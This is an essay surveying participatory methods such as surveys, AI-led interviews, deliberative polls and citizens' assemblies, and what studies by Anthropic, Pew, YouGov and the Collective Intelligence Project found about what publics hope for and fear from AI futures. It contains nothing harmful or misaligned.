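# Participatory methods for finding out what publics want from AI futures

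## What it means to ask the public about AI futures

Participatory methods are ways of asking ordinary people about a question that experts or officials would otherwise settle among themselves. In the 2020s, AI companies, researchers and governments began applying them to artificial intelligence. Some give thousands of people the same short list of questions. Others interview people at length, or bring a few hundred together to hear evidence and discuss it. Most of these exercises concern today's AI, such as which uses people will accept and which rules companies should follow. A few concern what kind of society people would want to live in if AI could do most of the work.

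So far, a small group of people has supplied most of the answers to that larger question. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts existing visions into five rough groups. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) In one group, abundance makes cooperation more rewarding than conflict. In another, many communities pursue their own ideals, and people may leave any community they dislike. In a third, humanity bargains with its AI successors for a bounded share of the universe. Most of these visions come from philosophers and AI theorists. The heads of AI companies usually talk about cured diseases and cheap energy, and they often cite the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks as a model. Even this small group has produced few visions. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from a research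 group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, opens with the complaint that almost no one has described a good outcome after superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every domain. The team behind the forecast AI 2027 published a positive scenario in July 2026, and *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026), a forum thread on the scenario, lists six authors for it.

A future imagined by one novelist or a small group may well be one that billions of people would like, but nobody can know that without asking them, and there is some reason to doubt it. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on threats to human survival, argues that the moral outlook dominant in that field does not represent wider human preferences and recommends deliberative democratic processes as one remedy.

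### Existential hope

Much of the interest in positive visions goes under the name "existential hope". Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. The opposite is an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which expected value is much higher than before. "Eucatastrophe" is Tolkien's word for the sudden good turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. They give the example of a world under a totalitarian regime with only a slight prospect of escape. If a free future is worth 100 and the regime nothing, a 1% chance of escape gives an expected value of 1, and escape raises it to 100. "Value" here means whatever we care about and want in the world,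 so the definitions work for any ideal but don't help in choosing one or in deciding who "we" are.

The term has since taken on a broader meaning. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, uses it for a general way of looking at the future, according to elteerkers, who runs the institute's existential hope programme, and Skoglund. Foresight lists safe fusion energy as a possible eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt sets a much higher standard, and has doubted that even automating all the labour needed to keep everyone in comfort would meet it.

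Advocates want widely shared pictures of the future because they expect these to help people coordinate. Foresight's chief executive, Allison Duettmann, quoted by elteerkers and Skoglund, describes the aim as producing "the common knowledge needed to coordinate toward beautiful futures". Common knowledge requires more than agreement, since two rival governments might both prefer to develop AI slowly and carefully and still race if neither knows the other's preference. In his 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe argues that if safe development would bring vast benefits to all sides and unsafe development vast losses, it is foolish to fight over relative shares when the fight makes safety less likely. A simple, broadly appealing vision of the benefits might persuade the parties of this, so Dafoe lists as an open research question what publics, cultural groups, elites and companies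 want from AI, both soon and in the long run. Conn (2018), in *Planning for Existential Hope*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme technological risks, says that society must first determine what its collective future should be.

The argument is a reason to want a shared vision, because a vision can coordinate only the people who accept it. It is also a reason to want a simple one, but a vision simple enough for everyone may be too vague to coordinate anything.

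### Hopes, visions and policies

Someone who wants to know what people want from AI can ask for different things. One is a hope for the respondent's own life, as in "What would you most like AI to do for you in the next ten years?" Another is a vision, a description of a future society that people would welcome, as in "Describe a country in 2050 that has used AI well. Who works, who owns the machines, and who decides?" A third is a view on a present policy, as in "Should a company have to pass a government test before it releases a powerful AI model?"

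Personal hopes, visions for society and policy views are different kinds of answer, and one can't be inferred from another. A nurse who hopes that AI will give her free evenings has not said how her country should share out income, and her hope is compatible with societies she would hate. An analyst also can't simply add hopes together, because some are for positional goods, whose worth depends on others not having them. *Mapping Positive Visions* points out that these goods stay scarce however rich everyone becomes. For example, a million people may each hope for the house with the best view in town. Policy views don't reveal people's visions either, since two people may both back the government test, one because she wants superintelligence never to arrive and the other because he wants it to arrive safely.

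People may not need a vision, though. Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly has defended a similar outlook, "protopia", in which people solve the most urgent problems one at a time. If that is right, polls on present policies would be enough. Forethought replies that superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and that people will need some way to rank them, for instance when they must choose between speeding AI up to cure disease and slowing it down to gain security. In the same essay, it concedes that utopias have a bad record, since designs that looked perfect to one generation looked dystopian to later ones. It proposes "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society could steer towards a very good future without having picked one yet. A viatopia would probably have material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe and a wide range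 of options still open.

Viatopia still counts as a vision because it describes a state of society, but it specifies a process instead of a destination. Anyone consulting the public therefore has to choose which of the two to ask about. People who cannot say what the year 2100 should look like may still have firm ideas about who should decide.

### The methods

People usually answer conventional polls unprepared. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* attributes this to "rational ignorance", meaning that a citizen has little reason to study a public question or weigh its trade-offs, so a poll records surface impressions. The problem is probably worse for AI futures, which many respondents will be considering for the first time.

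The usual remedy is deliberation, structured discussion in which people hear evidence and each other's reasons before they judge. The views they hold afterwards are called their considered opinions. A whole country cannot deliberate this way, so organisers convene a mini-public, a small group that resembles the larger population and studies and discusses the question on its behalf. They normally select its members by sortition, a lottery with quotas for traits such as age, sex and education. They use quotas because people who accept an invitation tend to differ from those who decline.

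The two best-known designs, the deliberative poll and the citizens' assembly, differ in what the group is meant to produce. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, then send its members balanced briefing materials and invite them for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, work out questions, and put them to competing experts and politicians. At the end they answer the original survey again. They take no vote, as Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate, Please?* observes of a recent American case, and each person's answers are private. A citizens' assembly makes collective decisions. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* describes people selected by lottery who spend significant time learning and deliberating "to find common ground and form collective recommendations". A deliberative poll can therefore succeed even if the group ends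 up evenly divided, whereas a divided assembly has to find wording that most members can support or report that it failed.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways to govern new technologies, uses the newer label "alignment assembly" for a process that gathers public input on AI for a named decision-maker. An alignment assembly is defined by who receives the input, so it may borrow its format from any of the other methods. It often runs online, where participants vote on each other's short statements. Software can then rank the statements by bridging, which means how far groups that usually disagree both accept them.

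| Method | Who takes part | How long | Do they learn first? | Must they agree? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Usually a sample of one or several thousand | Minutes | No | No | Percentages for fixed answers |
| Mass interview | Hundreds to many thousands, often volunteers | Minutes to an hour or more | No | No | Themes and quotations from open answers |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, typically 200 to 500 | About a weekend, or online sessions | Yes | No | Private answers before and after |
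| Citizens' assembly | Dozens to a few hundred, by sortition | From a day to many weekends | Yes | Enough to pass recommendations by vote | Joint recommendations |
| Alignment assembly | Varies; often hundreds or more, online | Minutes to days | Sometimes | No, though bridging rewards agreement | Ranked statements or proposals for a named decision-maker |

Each of these formats can be used for more than one kind of question. Organizers can use a survey to ask about a whole society, or an assembly to ask about parking. But a body that pays for a long deliberation usually has a decision to make, so it tends to ask about policy.

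### Representative and action-guiding

The results of asking the public can be judged by how representative and how action-guiding they are. They are representative to the extent that the participants, or their views, match the population the participants are said to speak for. They are action-guiding if they are specific enough to favour one available decision over another.

Deliberation complicates the first test because it is supposed to change minds. When a sample of South Koreans met in 2011 to discuss unification with the North, the share who wanted their country to possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. The Deliberative Democracy Lab holds that such changes represent the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become informed. But the actual public had not taken part in the deliberation, and presumably still leaned toward wanting nuclear weapons. A mini-public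 that starts out representative can therefore become less so if the method works. Anyone who cites its results ought to say whether they mean the actual public or a hypothetical, informed one.

The second test is easy to fail without noticing. Nearly everybody will vote for the sentence "AI should benefit everyone", including people who disagree about what it requires. For example, a company that has built a powerful new model could publish it for anyone to download, sell access under its own rules, or not release it at all. Each option has sincere supporters who would say it is the one that benefits everyone.

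The two tests conflict if people accept only statements that permit the option they like best. A statement that everybody accepts must then permit everyone's favourite option, so the more people disagree, the less it can exclude. It can exclude more if some people accept it even though it rules out their first choice. They may do so because discussion has changed their minds, or because they prefer a settlement to a continuing dispute. Deliberation gives people an occasion to compromise, which is a reason to use it even when the public is well informed.

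A detailed vision does not necessarily guide action. *Mapping Positive Visions* finds that most existing visions describe a stable end state and skip the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing and it is unsettled who will hold power. A citizen could describe the schools, cities and working week of 2060 at length without helping a minister decide what to do now. Experts mostly have the opposite problem of producing specific plans that may lack public support, because they can write them without anyone else's agreement.

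### Where the methods came from

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, proposed the deliberative poll in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988. Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, traces the idea to the direct democracy of ancient Athens and George Gallup's opinion polls. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, observed that deliberation and political equality have proved hard to achieve together. A mass vote counts everyone equally but requires little thought, and a committee that thinks hard may represent few people. A deliberative poll is meant to achieve both by having a random sample of people deliberate. By the Stanford lab's count, organisers have run more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

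Citizens' assemblies and similar formats began in several countries. Česnulaitytė, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, traces the planning cell to Germany, the consensus conference to Denmark and the citizens' assembly to Canada. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, which counts events of at least one full day, describes a "deliberative wave" that started in the 1980s and gained momentum from about 2010. The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* reports that the organisation's database holds 733 cases from 1979 to 2023, 96% of them in member countries. Organisers who want to consult a world public on AI therefore have little precedent outside rich democracies. The format remains common in Germany, where *2025 review* (2026), a German round-up, counts 58 mini-publics begun or finished in 2025, down from a peak of 76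 in 2022.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded in 2023, brought these traditions to AI. In its first whitepaper, the project claims that people who argue about powerful technologies assume they must give up one of three goods: progress, safety or participation. It calls this the "transformative technology trilemma". Giving up safety leads to "capitalist acceleration", in which start-ups race ahead and the public takes part only as consumers and investors. Giving up participation leads to "authoritarian technocracy", in which a few trusted bodies control the technology and watch everyone else. The project cites China's Covid policy as one example. Giving up progress leads to "shared stagnation", in which people keep control local and forgo useful advances such as nuclear power. The project wants a fourth path that serves all three goods, and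 says this path includes better ways of finding out what people value.

The three paths in the whitepaper describe recognisable political camps, but the whitepaper does little to prove that the camps are mistaken, because it illustrates the paths without testing whether they are avoidable. It also defines "participation" as public input but uses the word for shopping and investing in the first path. The founders do not deny that trade-offs will sometimes be necessary. They ask that people make them in light of actual outcomes and preferences, and how much better methods would help with this is an empirical question. In their launch post, Siddarth, Huang and Wang promised to "prioritize pilots over papers". One of the first pilots in the whitepaper was a citizens' assembly on aligning AI with a group's values, which was to start with the present policy question of how companies should decide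 on the deployment of language models.

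## What people say they hope for in surveys and interviews

In late 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, ran two large studies of what people want from AI. In one, an AI interviewer asked Claude users an open question and followed up on their answers. In the other, the polling firm YouGov asked Americans to choose three hopes from a list of 17. Most of the interviewees wanted help with their own work and daily lives, whereas the Americans most often chose curing diseases. Both studies mainly covered hopes, fears and present policy, and they provide little evidence about what kind of society people would welcome.

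### The magic-wand interviews

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited people with personal Claude accounts to a 10-to-15-minute conversation with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, led the study. Anthropic believes it is the largest qualitative study ever, meaning one that collects people's own words. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls the claim plausible because the earlier record-holders had at most about 60,000 participants.

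Anthropic reports that the central question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted each conversation into one of nine categories by the person's main wish.

| Category | Share | What the person mainly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | To hand off routine tasks and do better work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Growth, emotional wellbeing or better health |
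| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules, planning and mental load |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, hobbies and rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income, investments or an escape from money troubles |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress on disease, poverty, inequality or climate |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | To start or expand a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | A personal teacher |
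| Creative expression | 5.6% | To make art, games, music, films or books |

Only 9.4% of the Claude users gave a mainly social answer, but the share who would describe a better society if someone asked them to is probably higher, because the question was about what AI would do "for you". Two participants published their transcripts, as *anthropic research subject #80,508* and *Interview with Claude* (2025), and the wording they both received is even more clearly about private life. They were asked what they would choose if AI could help "with anything in your life", and a plan to end world poverty would not really answer that. Each person's answer also got only one label, so a teacher who wanted less marking for herself and good schools for every child would count once, under whichever wish Claude judged to be the main one.

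Even within the 9.4%, many answers express hopes for the world and not just for the respondent, but fall short of a vision because they don't say how society would be run. People in this group most often talked about health care, such as earlier cancer detection and faster drug development, often because they had lost a relative or lived with a chronic illness. Education came next, with people in poorer countries hoping that AI would make good teaching less dependent on wealth.

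### What the follow-up questions changed

Many interviewees began by talking about productivity. Anthropic reports that when the interviewer asked what their wish would make possible, other priorities came up, especially family and free time. A white-collar worker in Colombia said that being more efficient at work had let them spend an evening cooking with their mother. A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less effort on clients' problems and read more books. Anthropic concludes that most of the wishes were about living better rather than just working faster.

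It does not say how many people's answers changed in this way, and some of the change may come from the method. If an interviewer keeps asking what a goal is for, nearly everyone will arrive at time, family or happiness, since few people want an empty inbox for its own sake. Sometimes the interviewer also supplied the answer. In *Interview with Claude*, a visual effects artist asked for an assistant that would keep a calendar and order groceries. The interviewer asked whether the deeper goal was to "free up mental bandwidth", and the artist agreed. "Reducing mental burden" is part of Anthropic's definition of the life management category. The suggestion was probably a good guess, since the artist went on to describe the difficulty of living with ADHD. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, the interviewer similarly asked what handing off research and planning would free the participant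 to do, and the participant kept talking about work.

The deeper answers are also harder to act on. A company can build a tool that sorts email, but it can't do much for someone who wants more evenings with their mother if an employer fills each saved hour with new tasks. One French freelance software engineer told the interviewer that the ratio of work to rest hadn't changed at all.

### Hopes and fears in the same person

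After asking about hopes, the interviewer asked whether AI might develop in ways contrary to the person's vision or values. For this question, Claude could assign several labels to one interview, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average. The most common were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%), and loss of human autonomy (22%). About 11% had no concerns.

Anthropic found that hopes and fears about the same capability tended to occur in the same people, and concluded that people don't divide into optimists and pessimists. It examined five pairs of hopes and fears, such as learning from AI and losing the habit of thinking for oneself. People who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. The link was weakest between hoping to earn more through AI and fearing losing work to it.

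The interview design favours this result. The interviewer asked what would be contrary to the vision the person had just described, so somebody who had praised AI as a patient listener at 3 a.m. had an obvious reason to think about dependence. Anthropic concedes that the interview may have encouraged such answers, but argues that if it had produced the pattern, the effect would have been roughly equal across the five pairs, and it was not. That doesn't follow, because some hopes have more obvious downsides than others, so the question could have affected the pairs unequally.

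*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults, who rated AI's benefits and risks for society separately in June 2025. Its chapter *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports that 25% rated the benefits high, 57% rated the risks high, and 15% did both. So about three in five of the people who saw high benefits also saw high risks, about the same share as in the whole sample. This supports Anthropic's point that hope doesn't rule out fear, but it doesn't suggest that hopeful people are more fearful than others.

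### Differences between regions

Claude rated 67% of the interviews as positive about AI overall, and at least 60% in every country Anthropic charted. People in South America, Africa and much of Asia were more positive than Europeans and North Americans. People in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America more often wanted to start a business, and described AI as a way around a lack of capital. An entrepreneur in Uganda said funding is very hard for someone from Africa to get. Learning was the main wish of 14% in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. People in North America and Oceania more often wanted help managing their lives. East Asia had the highest shares of people wanting personal transformation (19%) and financial independence (15%), and people there often linked money to caring for their parents.

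Fears also varied by region. Western Europeans stood out for worrying about surveillance and privacy (17%, compared with 7% of East Asians). East Asians worried more about losing the ability to think (18%). In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests that people in poorer countries may see AI more as a way to get ahead than as a threat, or that job losses feel abstract where most workplaces don't yet use AI. It also warns that Claude users are probably early adopters, and that they may be even less typical of the population in countries where few people use Claude.

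### Choosing from a list

Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the first Anthropic Public Record survey (Anthropic, 2026). When asked for their top three hopes for AI, 48% included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. Helping people with disabilities came second (36%), followed by technological progress and making life easier in general (23% each). Therapy and relief from loneliness were at the bottom. If everyone had picked three of the 17 items at random, each item would have got about 18%, so people chose curing disease far more often than chance would predict, but the items at 23% only slightly more often.

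To report their fears, respondents could select any number of 20 harms and then say how worried they were. Job loss led with 64%, ahead of people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). These figures include everyone who answered above the lowest point of a five-point scale, so they combine mild and severe worry. Job loss was the top fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and in every state.

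The questions about safeguards concern present policy. When respondents chose what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% included holding AI companies legally liable for harm, 44% putting safety before growth, 29% independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% slowing development for safety. Of the two leading answers, liability is the more useful guide to policy because it favours one kind of law over another. "Safety before growth" doesn't specify how much growth to give up, and far fewer people chose slowing development, which is one way to put safety first. Some may have left it out because they had only three choices.

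Most respondents (71%) supported government involvement in AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. For comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts.

### How the format shapes the answer

Almost half of the survey respondents chose curing disease. In the interviews, fewer than a tenth of people had a main wish for society, and that includes those who talked about medicine. The two studies differ in several ways, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. The survey respondents came from the wider public and chose from wishes they were given. The interviewees were Claude users who were asked about their own lives and had to think of a wish themselves.

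Pew Research Center asked the general public an open question about society, which helps to separate these explanations. Among the quarter who rated AI's benefits high, 41% gave greater efficiency as the main reason. Another 23% mentioned expanded human and technological abilities, a category that includes medical advances, science in general and access to information. So even when asked about society, people mentioned efficiency more often than cures. The comparison is imperfect because Pew asked only people who already expected large benefits, and asked them to explain a rating instead of stating a hope. But it suggests that many people who value a cure for cancer very highly when they see it on a list would not have brought it up themselves.

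Fears show the same effect more strongly. Only 6.7% of the interviewees raised the danger that AI could escape human control or cause extinction. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Roser, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). The different populations and dates may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a second analysis of the interviews, warns that its measures depend on what people happen to mention. Open interviews therefore show how many people brought up a view, and many others may hold it without mentioning it.

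Closed questions show what people prefer among options that someone else wrote. They are usually more useful than open questions for deciding priorities, provided the list of options is good. Open questions show what is on people's minds, so they are needed to find out what should be on the list.

Wording can also create apparent conflicts. In the Anthropic survey, people who used AI at work every day were less worried about job loss than people who never used it (54% versus 70%). In the interviews, people whose jobs overlapped most with what Claude does were three times as likely to see a threat as those whose jobs overlapped least. Among interviewees whose work AI had sped up, those with the largest speedups were the most nervous. But the survey respondents were judging the danger to jobs in general, while Anthropic counted interviewees who thought their own role was at risk. A programmer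 might reasonably think that her own job is at risk even if most jobs are safe.

The order of questions also matters. Anthropic's interviewer always asked about hopes before fears, and Anthropic acknowledges that people may have lingered on the positive and put less effort into later answers. Asking half the participants about fears first would have shown how large this effect was.

### Claude as interviewer and coder

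In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, Penn State researchers Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) object to the whole procedure. They argue that an AI interviewer has no life history to help it understand another person and can't reflect on how its own assumptions shape the conversation. They also point out that Anthropic did not disclose the instructions behind the follow-up questions. The disclosure objection is more serious for these results. Anthropic mainly used the interviews to count what people want, which takes less empathy than understanding someone's life, but readers can't judge the counts without knowing how the interviewer steered the conversations.

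Experiments on AI interviewing have had mixed results. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a person or a small AI model. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, though with so few participants they could have missed a moderate one. The interviews were about seeking help with studies, which students know from experience, so the results may not apply to questions about the future.

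AI interviews can also change what people think. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) asked 2,243 Americans about immigration and tariffs. Some answered only fixed questions, and others also discussed their answers with an AI interviewer. Both groups answered the fixed questions again later in the session. Those who had talked to the AI changed their answers more often, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs, and moved slightly towards the extremes. An AI interview is thus a little like deliberation, but without the evidence or the other people. The changes were small, but the issues were familiar. Opinions about life with advanced AI may be easier to change because fewer people have settled ones.

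Claude also did the coding, and Austin and colleagues' work is partly reassuring about its reliability. When they had a language model label comments one at a time, they found just four clear errors in a sample of 300. The model did badly when it summarised many interviews together and estimated how common each reason was. In one run it rated family and humanitarian concerns as highly prevalent, although 14% of respondents mentioned them, and the lack of a criminal record as only moderately prevalent, although 49% did. Anthropic's classifiers also worked on one conversation at a time, but their task was harder. If someone starts by talking about email and ends by talking about their mother, Claude must decide whether their main wish was professional excellence or time freedom. The order of the categories in the results depends partly on many such decisions.

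Ratings of mood are even less certain. In tests for an earlier study, Anthropic found that one of its classifiers correctly labeled 92.4% of film reviews as positive or negative, but only 67.6% of tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Human coders or another company's model could recode a sample of the magic-wand interviews to check how much the shares depend on Claude's coding.

Self-reports are another weak point. In a pilot with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic (2025) found that 65% described AI's main role in their work as helping them rather than doing tasks for them, while actual Claude conversations were split almost evenly between the two. This is a reason for caution about the 81% of interviewees who said AI had already taken a step towards their vision, though it doesn't prove that people misdescribe what they do, because the samples differed.

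### Anthropic as the commissioning body

Anthropic paid for both studies, chose the questions and published the results. It doesn't seem to have hidden unwelcome results, since the finding that AI companies are the least trusted institution appears near the top of its announcement. Its influence is easier to see in the questions. Anthropic states that it uses the December interviews for research and to improve its models and services. One would expect a product company to ask "what would AI do for you?", while a finance ministry might have asked who should own AI systems.

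The AI interviewer also told participants that it came from Anthropic and that their answers would help shape the company's thinking. In its report on the pilot, Anthropic lists as a limitation that people may answer differently when an AI asks them about AI. In *Inviting hard questions* (July 2026), Anthropic presented the interviews and the survey as groundwork for understanding the public's hopes and concerns, and promised to report on what it does in response to questions that people send in.

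### What independent surveys find

Independent pollsters more often ask people for their overall view of AI than for their hopes, and the answers are much more negative than the 67% in the interviews. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 that used random sampling, and in all of them more people were negative than positive. Pew found 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. A survey by Gallup and Bentley University also found 9% positive. In Quinnipiac's survey, 34% expected more good than harm and 55% expected more harm than good. Part of this difference comes from the answer options. Pew allowed people to say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Roser left out polls of volunteer panels, such as YouGov's, because he considers them prone to bias.

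The surveys partly agree with Anthropic about party differences. Pew found 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. This fits Anthropic's observation that Americans differ mainly in the intensity of their views, because YouGov's question measured intensity. The parties may also have moved apart since 2025. In Britain, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found that political orientation shapes how people perceive AI's benefits and concerns.

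The British data come from a survey of 3,513 UK residents that NatCen carried out in November 2024 for two research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) covers particular uses, such as facial recognition by the police and the assessment of cancer risk, and respondents could name both benefits and concerns for each. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* cites this survey, among others, as evidence that people feel more positive about well-defined uses with tangible benefits, and gives cancer risk as the example. This is consistent with the popularity of curing disease in the Public Record. Like the Americans, the British also want rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% would be more comfortable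 with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% in the previous survey.

People can hope AI will bring a cure and still doubt that it will improve ordinary medicine. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans were split on whether AI would make patients' health better or worse, and that 60% were uncomfortable with its use for tasks like diagnosis and treatment. In Anthropic's survey, the Americans who used AI most were disproportionately young and less worried than average. But *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad both for society and for themselves, so the heaviest users' views probably aren't typical of their generation.

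A May 2026 poll by Elon University had a question that was closer to being about a whole society. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) gave US adults two opposing statements about life after AI takes over much of what people do. 64% thought AI would undermine our sense of purpose and meaning, and 36% thought it would let us find more. This may not conflict with the interviews, in which so many people wanted AI to free up their time, because the pessimistic statement was about AI replacing people in "most tasks" and the optimistic one was about freeing them from "most routine tasks". A nurse who wants AI to do her paperwork, but wants to keep caring for her patients herself, could agree with both.

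## Asking people to describe or choose a whole society

Elon University asked Americans what they expect from a society in which AI does most tasks. Researchers who want to know what kind of society people would prefer have used two methods. Some describe possible futures and ask people to choose one. This takes minutes, so a researcher can question thousands of people and count the answers, but people can choose only from the futures the researcher has imagined. Other researchers bring people together for several hours to build a future of their own. This lets participants do the imagining, but few people have a day to spare, and the results from different groups are hard to combine.

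### Guaranteed jobs or a guaranteed income

In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project worked with the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with sharing the wealth from AI, to ask people to choose between two societies. The question was part of the Project's eighth Global Dialogue, an online exercise in which participants answer questions and vote on one another's answers. The Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 1,041 people in 64 countries took part. They imagined a future in which AI handles most tasks, and chose between a "Guaranteed Jobs Society", with shorter hours and better conditions, and a "Guaranteed Income Society", where work is no longer central. More people chose the jobs society (52%) than the income society (39%).

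Jobs led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America. In North America the margin was smaller, 47.2% to 40.8%, and the project calls the result essentially even. People in financial difficulty also preferred jobs, except those who disliked their current job, who split about equally. The project says the dialogue is not a representative poll of any country. It recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and 67% of participants were under 35.

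People who chose jobs wrote that work gives them identity, purpose and company. One wrote that "working is part of my purpose in life", and 60% agreed. People who chose the income also wanted purpose, but expected to find it outside a job. Sixty-two percent agreed that people "can do meaningful things without having to work just to survive". An undecided participant wrote that an income gives freedom, that work often gives purpose and social connection, and that balancing the two is hard. This statement got more agreement, at 72%, since it recommends neither society and supporters of both could accept it.

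Much of the disagreement was about what people would do with their time. Some who chose jobs predicted that a guaranteed income would lead to idleness, drink and crime, and participants were sharply divided over such predictions. For example, 10% of Buddhist participants agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and decadence, compared with 75% of participants in Indonesia, though some of these groups must be small because there were only 16 people per country on average. If predictions like this separate people who chose jobs from those who chose a guaranteed income, good evidence about how people live on a guaranteed income might change more minds than an argument about values.

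The wording probably led more people to choose the jobs society. It was described as having shorter hours and better conditions, while the income society was described as one where work would no longer matter much. Only 26.6% of participants said their present job met their own standard of a good job, although 66.8% said it made a meaningful contribution to the world. So at least about half of those who chose the jobs society don't have a good job now. The project likewise concludes that people are defending what jobs could provide rather than the jobs they hold. It is unknown how many would still choose the jobs society if it had today's hours and conditions. Participants also couldn't choose a society with both a guaranteed income and plenty of jobs for those who want them, which would seem to satisfy most of the reasons for either choice.

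### Why and how to share the wealth

The project was meant to inform a current policy debate. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies. Alex Bores, while running for Congress, proposed an "AI dividend" as insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI. The 52% for jobs isn't evidence against either plan, because a country could pay a dividend and also guarantee work.

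Participants' reasons for sharing are more informative. The most common, given by 46%, was that AI builds on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% as payment for the personal data that companies had used to train AI without consent. Compensation for lost jobs was the most common reason in only two regions, Europe (41% to 39%) and the Middle East and North Africa (50%).

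The project argues that these reasons lead to different policies. Compensation leads to safety nets, which are temporary and go only to people who have suffered a loss, while a collective achievement should bring a collective return. Some other answers fit this reading. For a global fund, 64% would serve the poorest regions first even if AI had not caused their poverty, so they were not treating the fund as compensation. But 55% preferred to give more to fewer people in genuine need when the budget is limited, whereas people who inherit something in common would normally expect equal shares. Many participants apparently also believe that need comes first, which the idea of a common inheritance doesn't imply.

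Participants also said how they would run the fund. While it was just starting, 52% preferred a small team of experts, but once it reached global scale, 69% preferred a large representative council. Their most common choice for selecting council members was expertise (48%), followed by elections (34%) and government appointments (11%). No such fund exists, but these answers are unusually practical as a guide to action. Anyone who followed them would have to keep governments from picking the council. It remains unclear who would judge the candidates' expertise, which is a serious gap because corruption was participants' most common worry about such a fund (48.7%). Participants also gave conflicting answers on whether AI's wealth should pay for public services or be distributed as cash.

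### Choosing whether to build superintelligence

Asking people to choose between jobs and income assumes that someone has built very capable AI. The Future of Life Institute has asked whether people want it built at all. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 people to respond to a questionnaire accompanying Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. The questions included whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Respondents also chose among 12 long-run futures from the book. Anyone could fill in the questionnaire, so the results describe people interested in Tegmark's subject rather than any country's public.

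The 12 futures are still interesting as a set of options. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two. In the "libertarian utopia", humans and superintelligences coexist peacefully thanks to property rights. In the "egalitarian utopia", humans live alongside cyborgs and uploads (minds that run on computers), with a guaranteed income and no property. A person who wants both property rights and a guaranteed income has to give up one of them. The choice is worse for people who would rather not have superintelligence, because none of the futures is an otherwise ordinary society that has agreed not to build it. The futures without it include an Orwellian surveillance state that bans the research, a return to life in the style of the Amish, and human extinction from other causes.

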